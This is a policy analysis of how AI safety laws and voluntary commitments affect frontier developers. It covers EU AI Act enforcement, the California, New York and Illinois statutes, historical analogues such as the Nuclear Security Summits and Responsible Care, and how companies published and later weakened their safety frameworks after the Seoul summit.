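The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and access to its model for testing. It can fine the developer up to 3% of turnover for refusing either request or supplying misleading information, which makes it risky to hide a bad test result by staying silent. Businesses that build products on a model can also complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules, and they may notice problems that officials would miss.

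Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer in the example earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, losing those sales for a year would cost it $12.5 billion, more than eight times the maximum fine. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider, and may accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. The possibility of a recall gives the provider good reason to offer them.

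New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. But the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed, which makes the rule closer to a registration requirement than a threat to exclude developers from the state.

Whistleblower protection helps outsiders learn what happens inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a substantial danger or a violation of the act to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

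These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier version of the Illinois bill contains similar protections, while New York's act has no whistleblower section.

Private citizens can't collect the penalties in any of the three state laws. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on their acts, while California's law has no such clause, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. But the documents these laws require could still help in a lawsuit under another law. Suppose a developer's framework promises a test before every launch, the developer skips it, and the model then injures someone. The victim's lawyers could use the framework to argue that the developer had recognised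 the risk and failed to meet its own standard. They would still have to prove that the failure caused the injury. Incident reports would be harder to obtain, because all three states exempt them from public records requests.

### Why a law can change conduct in other countries

A company may follow a strict foreign rule everywhere, even where the law doesn't require it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect. She argues that it occurs when the EU market is too valuable to leave, the EU is willing and able to enforce strict rules, companies can't avoid the rules by moving, and running separate versions would cost more than following the strict rule everywhere.

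In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this theory to the draft AI Act. They expected parts of the Act to spread both because companies would change their products worldwide and because other governments would copy the rules.

Whether a developer makes a regional version of a model depends on what the rule requires it to change. If a European rule limits which data a model can learn from, and following it everywhere costs $50 million while training a second model for Europe costs $300 million, the developer will train one model for the whole world. If a European rule instead requires a model to refuse certain requests, and refusing them everywhere would lose the developer $50 million in sales while a filter for European users costs $1 million, the developer will install the filter and leave the model unchanged elsewhere.

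Safety testing is closer to the first case. A developer that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in the United States, and is unlikely to fix a serious flaw in one market and ignore it in the other. But the developer could launch in the United States first and delay only the European launch, which costs less than training a second model. Americans would then be using the model before the European tests were complete.

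SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and model reports, so anyone in the world can read them. The EU's safety reports go to the AI Office, so other governments and the public learn less from them.

American legislators have also borrowed from one another. New York replaced its original definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold, and Illinois adopted the same threshold. A separate Illinois bill would let developers meet some of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under the EU AI Act's provision on codes of practice.

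### Why developers may act before a law applies

Developers often have to prepare for a law long before its deadline. They may spend months training a model and then sell it for a year or more, so a model they are designing now could still be on sale when a new rule applies. Building in the required tests and records is usually easier than adding them to a finished model. A developer that starts keeping records only a month before an Illinois audit in 2028 will also have little for the auditor to examine.

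Companies may also act early to influence the rules. If they can show that a practice works, legislators may adopt it instead of something more expensive. Signing the EU's Code in 2025 also gave companies a year of more lenient treatment before the Commission could fine them.

A legal deadline can give companies a reason to release a model sooner. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 could therefore gain two years to comply by releasing it that month.

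Some developers will wait to invest in compliance because the law may change. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment cutting its penalties in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A company that had spent heavily to avoid the original penalties might regret it. The safest early investments, such as better records of safety tests, would be useful under almost any version of the law.

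### Do disclosure laws only regulate paperwork?

Critics can object that a company could comply with much of SB 53 by publishing the required documents on time, without making any model safer. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, describes its own methods and summarises its own test results. The act doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model if the company's framework allows it.

The main reply to this objection is that the paperwork has to be true. A company that publishes test results must have run the tests, and one that describes a safeguard must use it, or it risks a penalty and being reported by its own staff. Illinois adds an outside check, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests may mark a move from disclosure alone towards verification. The objection is also much weaker against the AI Act, which requires companies to reduce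 systemic risks as well as describe them.

Under Illinois's law, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The duty to follow the framework may even encourage companies to write vaguer ones, because it is much easier to show that a developer broke a promise to delay any launch after a failed biological weapons test than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". New York's requirement to describe methods in detail could limit this, if the state is willing to reject vague frameworks.

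## What do other fields show about declarations and binding rules?

Governments and companies have been making non-binding promises about pollution and nuclear material since the 1980s, so the record is longer than it is for AI. These promises seem to have changed behaviour most when they specified something outsiders could count and someone later counted it. Even then, researchers disagree about how much of the change would have happened anyway, partly because binding rules often covered the same subject.

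### Cutting pollution in the North Sea

Ministers from the countries around the North Sea first met in Bremen in 1984. They had planned only one conference, according to the North Sea Conference's *Progress Report*, but accepted a British invitation to meet again, review the results of their decisions and agree further measures. In London in November 1987, they set targets to halve the hazardous substances and nutrients reaching the sea. A British minister's summary in *Pollution*, from the UK Parliament's Hansard record, also lists an end to dumping harmful industrial waste by the end of 1989 and a 65% cut in burning waste at sea.

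The North Sea conference declarations had no legal force, but they existed alongside binding rules. *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) describes three overlapping institutions: the conferences, the binding OSPAR Convention on the North-East Atlantic, and the EU. Governments later wrote many of the conferences' promises into national regulations and binding conventions, according to OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences*. A factory that cut its discharges in the early 1990s could have been responding to a minister's promise, a national permit or an EU rule.

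*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared efforts to protect the North Sea with efforts to reduce air pollution and limit fishing subsidies. It found that governments agreed to more ambitious goals when the text was not binding. This was more because governments could choose which countries and industries to include than because informal agreements avoid ratification, the advantage Lipson had emphasised. Binding rules were more likely to change behaviour because governments prepared them more thoroughly, unless they weakened the targets in the process. Part of this advantage came from intrusive checks, which governments can also add to a non-binding arrangement.

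Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, judged agreements by whether they led to changes in behaviour that helped solve the problem. A commentary from their project, *Compliance with Environmental Treaties* (1997), shows why they didn't rely on compliance as a measure. Russia kept many of its promises to cut pollution in the 1990s because its economy had shrunk. When a promise required costly action, such as monitoring radioactive waste dumped at sea, Russia often failed to keep it.

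The commentary is fairly positive about non-binding commitments when governments don't yet know what they can deliver. In the North Sea, these commitments let the most willing countries go further than the rest. The commentary also reports that many organisations besides the official ones checked what governments did, and that these checks worked together as a coordinated system.

But flexibility also let reluctant governments do less. The costly promises to cut nutrients applied only to pollution flowing into sensitive areas. Britain said its North Sea coast had no such areas, while Norway's parliament declared that its entire coast qualified, so the same text required a lot from Norway and almost nothing from Britain. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments have similar freedom because they set their own risk thresholds.

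The conferences may also have become less influential over time. *Are the International North Sea Conferences making progress?* credits the Bremen meeting with a major impact but finds little new momentum in the last few declarations. This evidence is weak because it comes from sorting the words in the declarations by "value", a method the article calls pseudo-scientific.

### Removing nuclear material

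President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep terrorists from obtaining material for a bomb. Leaders met four times between 2010 and 2016, and 53 countries took part. They agreed on a communiqué at each summit, but governments also brought their own pledges, known as "house gifts", and groups of countries made joint pledges.

Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, counted more than 935 commitments, an average of 18 per country. In April 2016, Obama put the total at about 260, and governments had carried out three-quarters of those, according to the White House (2016). The percentage of pledges kept therefore depends heavily on what counts as a pledge.

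The physical results are more informative. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for four bombs, and had removed all of it by 2012. Japan removed more than 500 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in 2016. In total, the White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that enough material for over 150 weapons left more than 50 facilities in 30 countries or was confirmed as diluted. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits* puts the weight at more than 1,500 kg, while the UK government puts it at almost 3,000 kg from 27 countries.

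The summits don't explain the whole fall in the number of countries with material usable in weapons. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that only 22 countries still had such material in 2018, down from more than 50. The higher figure describes an earlier peak, and the United States had been helping other countries remove and secure the material since the Soviet Union collapsed. During the summits, at least eight participating countries eliminated their stocks.

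The White House argued that these steps would almost certainly not all have happened without the pressure that summits put on leaders. It was judging its own project, but the claim is plausible because leaders needed something to announce and everyone knew when they would next meet. Governments also ratified an important amendment to the treaty on protecting nuclear material much faster during these years, and just before the last summit it had enough ratifications to enter into force.

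Governments didn't always comply with the treaty either, even though it was binding. It already required them to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about the laws they had passed to carry it out, but only a small portion did.

Progress slowed after the summits ended. The United States had little success persuading governments to bring similar pledges to IAEA meetings. Laura Holgate, who led American preparations for the summits, wrote in the report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The slowdown did not bring back uranium that had already left a country, but a company can revise a safety framework after the summit that prompted it.

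### What an 80% compliance score means

Since 1996, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored how well G7 governments keep their summit promises. Its analysts give each member +1 for fully keeping a promise, 0 for partly keeping it or having work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, so a promise that every member only partly kept would score 50%.

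van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give an average of 80% for the 2025 summit in Canada. The group assessed 20 of the summit's 148 commitments. Two of these were about AI, and both scored 88%, because six members (counting the EU as one) complied fully and two partly.

These scores are little evidence of influence. In one of the AI commitments, leaders promised to "sustain investments" in programmes that help smaller businesses adopt AI, which a government could do without changing anything. In the other, they promised to use AI to improve energy systems and supply chains. They did not ask developers to make their models safer in either commitment. Shamir and Khullar (2025) observed in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the leaders had mostly left governance of the leading models out of their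 discussions.

The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, while a general promise to take action that supports biodiversity scored 100%. One pair of promises doesn't prove a pattern, but Downs and colleagues would expect this result, because a government can get a high score by promising little.

### Promises by chemical companies

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Companies had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they chose their own targets for cutting pollution and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had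 never done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

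The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster than other companies.

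The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a trade association looking only at its members' emissions could have declared success. Non-members also began improving faster after 1990, possibly because Responsible Care drew public attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would underestimate the program's influence. The same could happen with the Seoul commitments if a company that didn't sign publishes a safety framework because its rivals have.

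King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants that the scholar Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members competed less with one another, and it was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical industry later moved closer to this model. By 2002, its trade association had replaced the original codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

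In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched 33/50, a voluntary programme named after its targets. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies agreed. They faced no penalty for dropping out or missing the targets, and the EPA offered little besides publicity and certificates. But American law already required factories to report these releases every year.

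The EPA announced that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. *Is there Life after Death?* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) reports that participants had cut their releases by 51% by the end of the programme, and other companies by 38%. But the baseline year was three years before the programme began, so any cuts companies made between 1988 and 1990 counted towards its success. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) found that the participants in its sample had already cut more than other companies during those years.

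Measuring only from 1991 to 1995 removes this head start, but the result then depends on which companies or facilities are compared:

| Cuts in the targeted chemicals, 1991–1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly owned companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All facilities of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% |
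| Facilities in the study, all owned by participating companies | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Vidovic and Khanna focused on the facilities in the last row. Some had made their own commitment to the EPA, while others only belonged to a company that had. After accounting for earlier emissions, regulatory pressure and local conditions, they found no clear effect from a facility's own commitment. The programme could still have affected whole companies. If a head office joined and told all its facilities to cut emissions, Vidovic and Khanna would have found little difference between those facilities.

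Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used facility-level data and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster. Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 facilities until 2013 and estimated that participation reduced emissions by as much as 66% during the programme and by another 20–30% afterwards, perhaps because companies had changed their production methods. But an earlier study by Vidovic and Khanna, cited in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008), found that the apparent effect vanished after accounting for changes over time.

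Researchers therefore still disagree about whether 33/50 worked, even though it had a numerical target, yearly data and thousands of factories to compare. The Seoul commitments have about 20 signatories and no comparable data, so a precise estimate of their effect is unlikely.

### Which of these conditions did the AI summits meet?

A measurable target makes failure visible. The Seoul commitments' deadline for safety frameworks was measurable, but it only required companies to produce a document, whereas governments at the nuclear summits could promise to remove a known quantity of uranium. For the risks themselves, the Seoul commitments let companies choose their own targets, as in Responsible Care. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can work as a "smoke screen" because it makes careless companies look like careful ones.

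The AI summits also had weaker regular review. The North Sea ministers met again partly to examine progress, and governments brought progress reports to the nuclear summits. The AI summits continued too, but each host changed the agenda, and in Paris governments only noted the earlier voluntary commitments. Governments also had nothing like the emissions data behind 33/50, which existed only because a law required it. The reports that developers must now publish under SB 53 could fill part of this gap, so a disclosure law may make voluntary promises easier to check.

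The threat of regulation was real in May 2024, at least in Europe, where the Council of the EU adopted the AI Act on the day the Seoul summit opened. King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, written for the Tuck School of Business, found that successful voluntary programmes rely on impartial checks and on either the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups. Unlike the nuclear plants, Seoul had no impartial checker backed by a regulator. A later section discusses how far companies make promises to prevent regulation.

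Cost probably mattered as well. Many research reactors could switch to uranium that is unsuitable for weapons, and some countries had foreign help in removing the old fuel. A developer that withholds a finished model has no such substitute and may lose customers to a rival. Leading AI developers are few, as nuclear plant operators were, which should make it easier for them to watch one another, but they compete much harder than the operators did.

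The comparison between AI and these other fields is weakest on measurement. A kilogram of uranium or mercury is the same from one year to the next, while AI models gain new abilities and developers keep revising their tests. A model could pass every test in a 2024 framework and still be dangerous in ways nobody had thought to test for. Victor himself warned against carrying lessons too far, even from one environmental problem to another. His *Enforcing International Law* argued that the evidence for relying on weak enforcement was misleading and did not apply to global warming.

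## What did companies do after the Seoul commitments?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework. At most nine or ten of them did so because of the summit. Only six of the frameworks contain the main things the signatories promised to include, and several companies have since weakened theirs.

The sixteen original signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish how they assess risks. Only companies that had not yet shared this had to publish something new, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). According to the text in AGORA, each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. Each also had to explain how it had chosen those thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross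 them.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists companies' safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version, from around the time of the deadline, names eleven companies that had published one. Nvidia was the twelfth by March, when METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

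| First framework | Original signatories | Companies that joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | None |
| Between Seoul and about the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (a draft) | Magic |
| By March 2025 | None | Nvidia |
| Only a related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

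IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists neither among the published frameworks.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, graded the sixteen original signatories soon after the deadline. It found that six had met the commitments in full, four had met them in part and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). This fits the table, in which ten of the sixteen published something that counts. But the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta and xAI among the companies that failed to deliver every part of the promise, even though both had published.

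Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework, a total that has not changed since March 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that eight had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the frameworks, including revisions from June 2026, and also found only twelve developers that had published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, confirms that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published one.

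A company that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks has probably never published a framework. Governments set no second deadline. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the most advanced models send their frameworks to the AI Office.

### How many frameworks can Seoul have caused?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so the commitments can have led at most nine companies to publish their first framework. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Seoul text drew on these three existing frameworks.

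There is better evidence that the three frameworks came from a non-profit's proposal than from an earlier summit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he and METR, the non-profit, developed the idea in 2023 and pitched it. In September of that year, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and all three companies answered in October. Anthropic had already published its framework on 19 September, and OpenAI's came in December, after the summit. The British request may have encouraged the companies to write down more of what they were doing.

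Google DeepMind published its first framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. It may have done so because it knew what it was about to sign. If so, the maximum number of companies that could have published because of the commitments rises from nine to ten. Magic is a reason to lower that number, because it published its policy in the summer of 2024 and joined the signatories only later. It was not fulfilling a commitment it had made, although the summit may have given it the idea.

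The best evidence that Seoul mattered is the timing. An upper bound doesn't show how many of these companies would have published anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the twelve frameworks to 2025, and METR had counted all twelve by March, so at least seven companies announced their first framework in the three months around the deadline. Without the deadline, it would be hard to explain why companies as different as Amazon, Cohere and G42 all did so at once.

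The EU's rules are the main alternative explanation for why these companies published frameworks. The AI Act was already law, and experts were drafting the Code of Practice while the companies wrote their frameworks, so any company that sold advanced models in Europe could expect to need a similar document. But the Act's duties for these models did not start until 2 August 2025, and the EU wanted the document sent to the AI Office. A company preparing only for the EU therefore had little reason to publish in February, or to publish the whole document. The Seoul commitments probably determined when most of these companies published, and perhaps whether they published at all, though some would have written a framework within a year anyway.

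METR writes that IBM and Samsung both published their documents in response to the Seoul commitments. This is more direct evidence of influence than exists for most of the twelve companies, but neither company's document is the framework for severe risks that it had promised.

### What the frameworks contain

The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model was the most demanding one in the Seoul text. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The first three companies had frameworks before the summit, so Seoul can have led to at most three or four of the complete frameworks, depending on whether Google DeepMind's counts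 as a result of the summit.

A framework can have all three elements without being strict. Google DeepMind and Meta both included exceptions that aren't in the Seoul text. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable".

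*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies said only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". They often did not say who would make the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

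These scores do not measure how far companies kept their Seoul promises, because the criteria require much more than the Seoul text does. Stelling and colleagues also scored only whether a written commitment was present, without judging how good it was or whether the company acted on it. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. The vague thresholds also seem inconsistent with the Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds have been breached.

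The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 are a useful comparison because they had no deadline. Wang and colleagues checked the public documents of sixteen companies, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored highest. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to do better, perhaps because the most careful or best-resourced companies signed first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies did best on measures such as watermarking, which help people recognise AI-generated content. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

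Cohere, Meta and Nvidia were among those eleven. Wang and colleagues used documents from up to the end of 2024, more than a year after all three companies had promised the White House to protect their model weights. By March 2025, all three had published frameworks that covered weight protection, according to METR. The Seoul deadline seems to have prompted disclosures that the open-ended White House promise had not. The comparison is rough because METR recorded only whether a framework included such measures, while Wang and colleagues looked for specific ones, such as a programme to detect insider threats. It also measures only disclosure, so the three companies may have been protecting their weights all along.

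It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute rates the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. Its rating for Anthropic is based on the company's own answer to a survey.

### Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris deadline. It did not publish safety test results with the release. A model card, which summarises a model's tests and limitations, followed on 16 April. Critics complained that the card was too short to show whether Google had followed its own framework, and Google later added more detail.

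Google said that the release was experimental and that it planned to publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping the commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

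The Seoul text doesn't settle the dispute. It requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and the missing document did not show that Google had failed to do so. It also requires "public transparency" about how companies carry out their commitments, but sets no deadline for it. The critics had a stronger case when they objected to the word "experimental". The Seoul text makes no exception for experimental releases, and a model can do the same harm whatever its developer calls it. If companies could use this label to delay their reports, the public would be using the model before seeing the safety results.

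A deadline made the difference here too. Google published its updated framework in time for the Paris summit, which had a fixed date and press attention. Seven weeks later, with no deadline for reporting on individual models, it released a model before publishing the report on it. California's SB 53 later set such a deadline by requiring large developers to publish a report when they release a new model.

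### How companies revised their frameworks

The Seoul commitments allow companies to change their frameworks as long as they tell the public and explain why. Zhu tested how clearly companies disclose and explain these changes. Seven of the twelve developers had published more than one version of their framework, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company.

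Of the 306 material changes companies made to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as improvements, slightly under half of all material changes weakened the frameworks. The 75% figure therefore fairly describes the changes to existing commitments, but not the changes to the frameworks overall.

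The results differ a lot between companies, as these revisions show:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Share of changes not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
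| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The last column shows the share of material changes for which the company's own explanation didn't tell readers that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. Across the eight revisions that companies explained, that share was 64%. For about half of these changes, the company did mention the type of commitment involved. Counting those changes as announced lowers the unannounced share to 30%.

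Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 70% of the changes that weakened their frameworks, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for models that would substantially speed up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with a speed-up from "historical rates", but its announcement said that it had sharpened its definitions. A company may have good reasons for such a change, since tests and knowledge improve, but the Seoul text requires it to give those reasons, and it hasn't done so if it doesn't mention the change. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of what had changed.

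The study has important limits. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The second coders were also Claude models, and their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was too low by the usual standard to support firm conclusions. They agreed much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. Anthropic makes Claude and wrote several of the documents, although the results for its largest revision are not flattering. Zhu had no comparable figures from another industry, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

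### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The largest weakening in Zhu's data came from Anthropic, the first company to publish this kind of framework. Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains this commitment.

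The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger security against theft by governments is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic will adopt the stronger measures if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

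Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The chief executive and the board approved the change unanimously.

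Anthropic also had a less obvious reason, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that the model had not. To make up for dropping the commitment, the company now promises to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and to grade itself against a published list of safety goals. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had achieved two of these goals.

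Many critics were not persuaded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. He asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. He also quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had never had any confidence in the policy. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused the industry of changing the standards it had set for itself. They noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

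Williams and Freund also viewed the change negatively at first but came to see it as the best of three bad options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which they thought unlikely. It could have kept the commitment and used an escape clause in a footnote. The clause originally covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version of the policy it let the company lower its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. The third option, which Anthropic chose, was to drop the commitment and explain why. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

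Their defence is reasonable on honesty, but in making it they concede the critics' main point. If Anthropic was never likely to pause, the old commitment gave the public false reassurance for more than two years. The escape clause is only a partial excuse, because Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the commitment was firm.

It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise. Its new policy makes the promise conditional on what competitors do, a condition that is not in the Seoul text. But the text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause alone, had not yet arisen, which means the company withdrew the promise before it was tested.

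This is close to what Downs and colleagues would have predicted. Anthropic is describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer that pauses alone loses its position while the others carry on. A conditional promise could work if all the important companies joined and could check one another's safeguards. But no Seoul signatory has to let a competitor or an outside inspector verify what it does.

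The old policy did change Anthropic's behaviour when complying was less burdensome. According to Williams and Freund, Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, emphasised how much effort the company had put into its current protections under the old one. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change a company's practices and not only its documents, although it comes from an insider. The framework was not a result of the Seoul summit, because Anthropic had published it eight months earlier.

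Some supporters of these frameworks had always seen them as a step towards law. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that the frameworks depend heavily on governments turning them into regulation. Anthropic's policy says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. Williams and Freund replied that any company that believes this should campaign harder for stronger rules.

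## What did companies change when laws took effect?

Laws have changed what AI companies write and what they have to tell regulators. There is much less public evidence that they have changed testing, release decisions or security. This is partly because the laws are new. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. During the year when the EU's rules applied but the Commission couldn't enforce them, several of the largest developers did not carry out one of the simplest duties.

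### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists Chinese AI companies as notable non-signatories. Since signing doesn't change a company's legal duties, comparing signatories with non-signatories shows at most what the Code adds to the AI Act.

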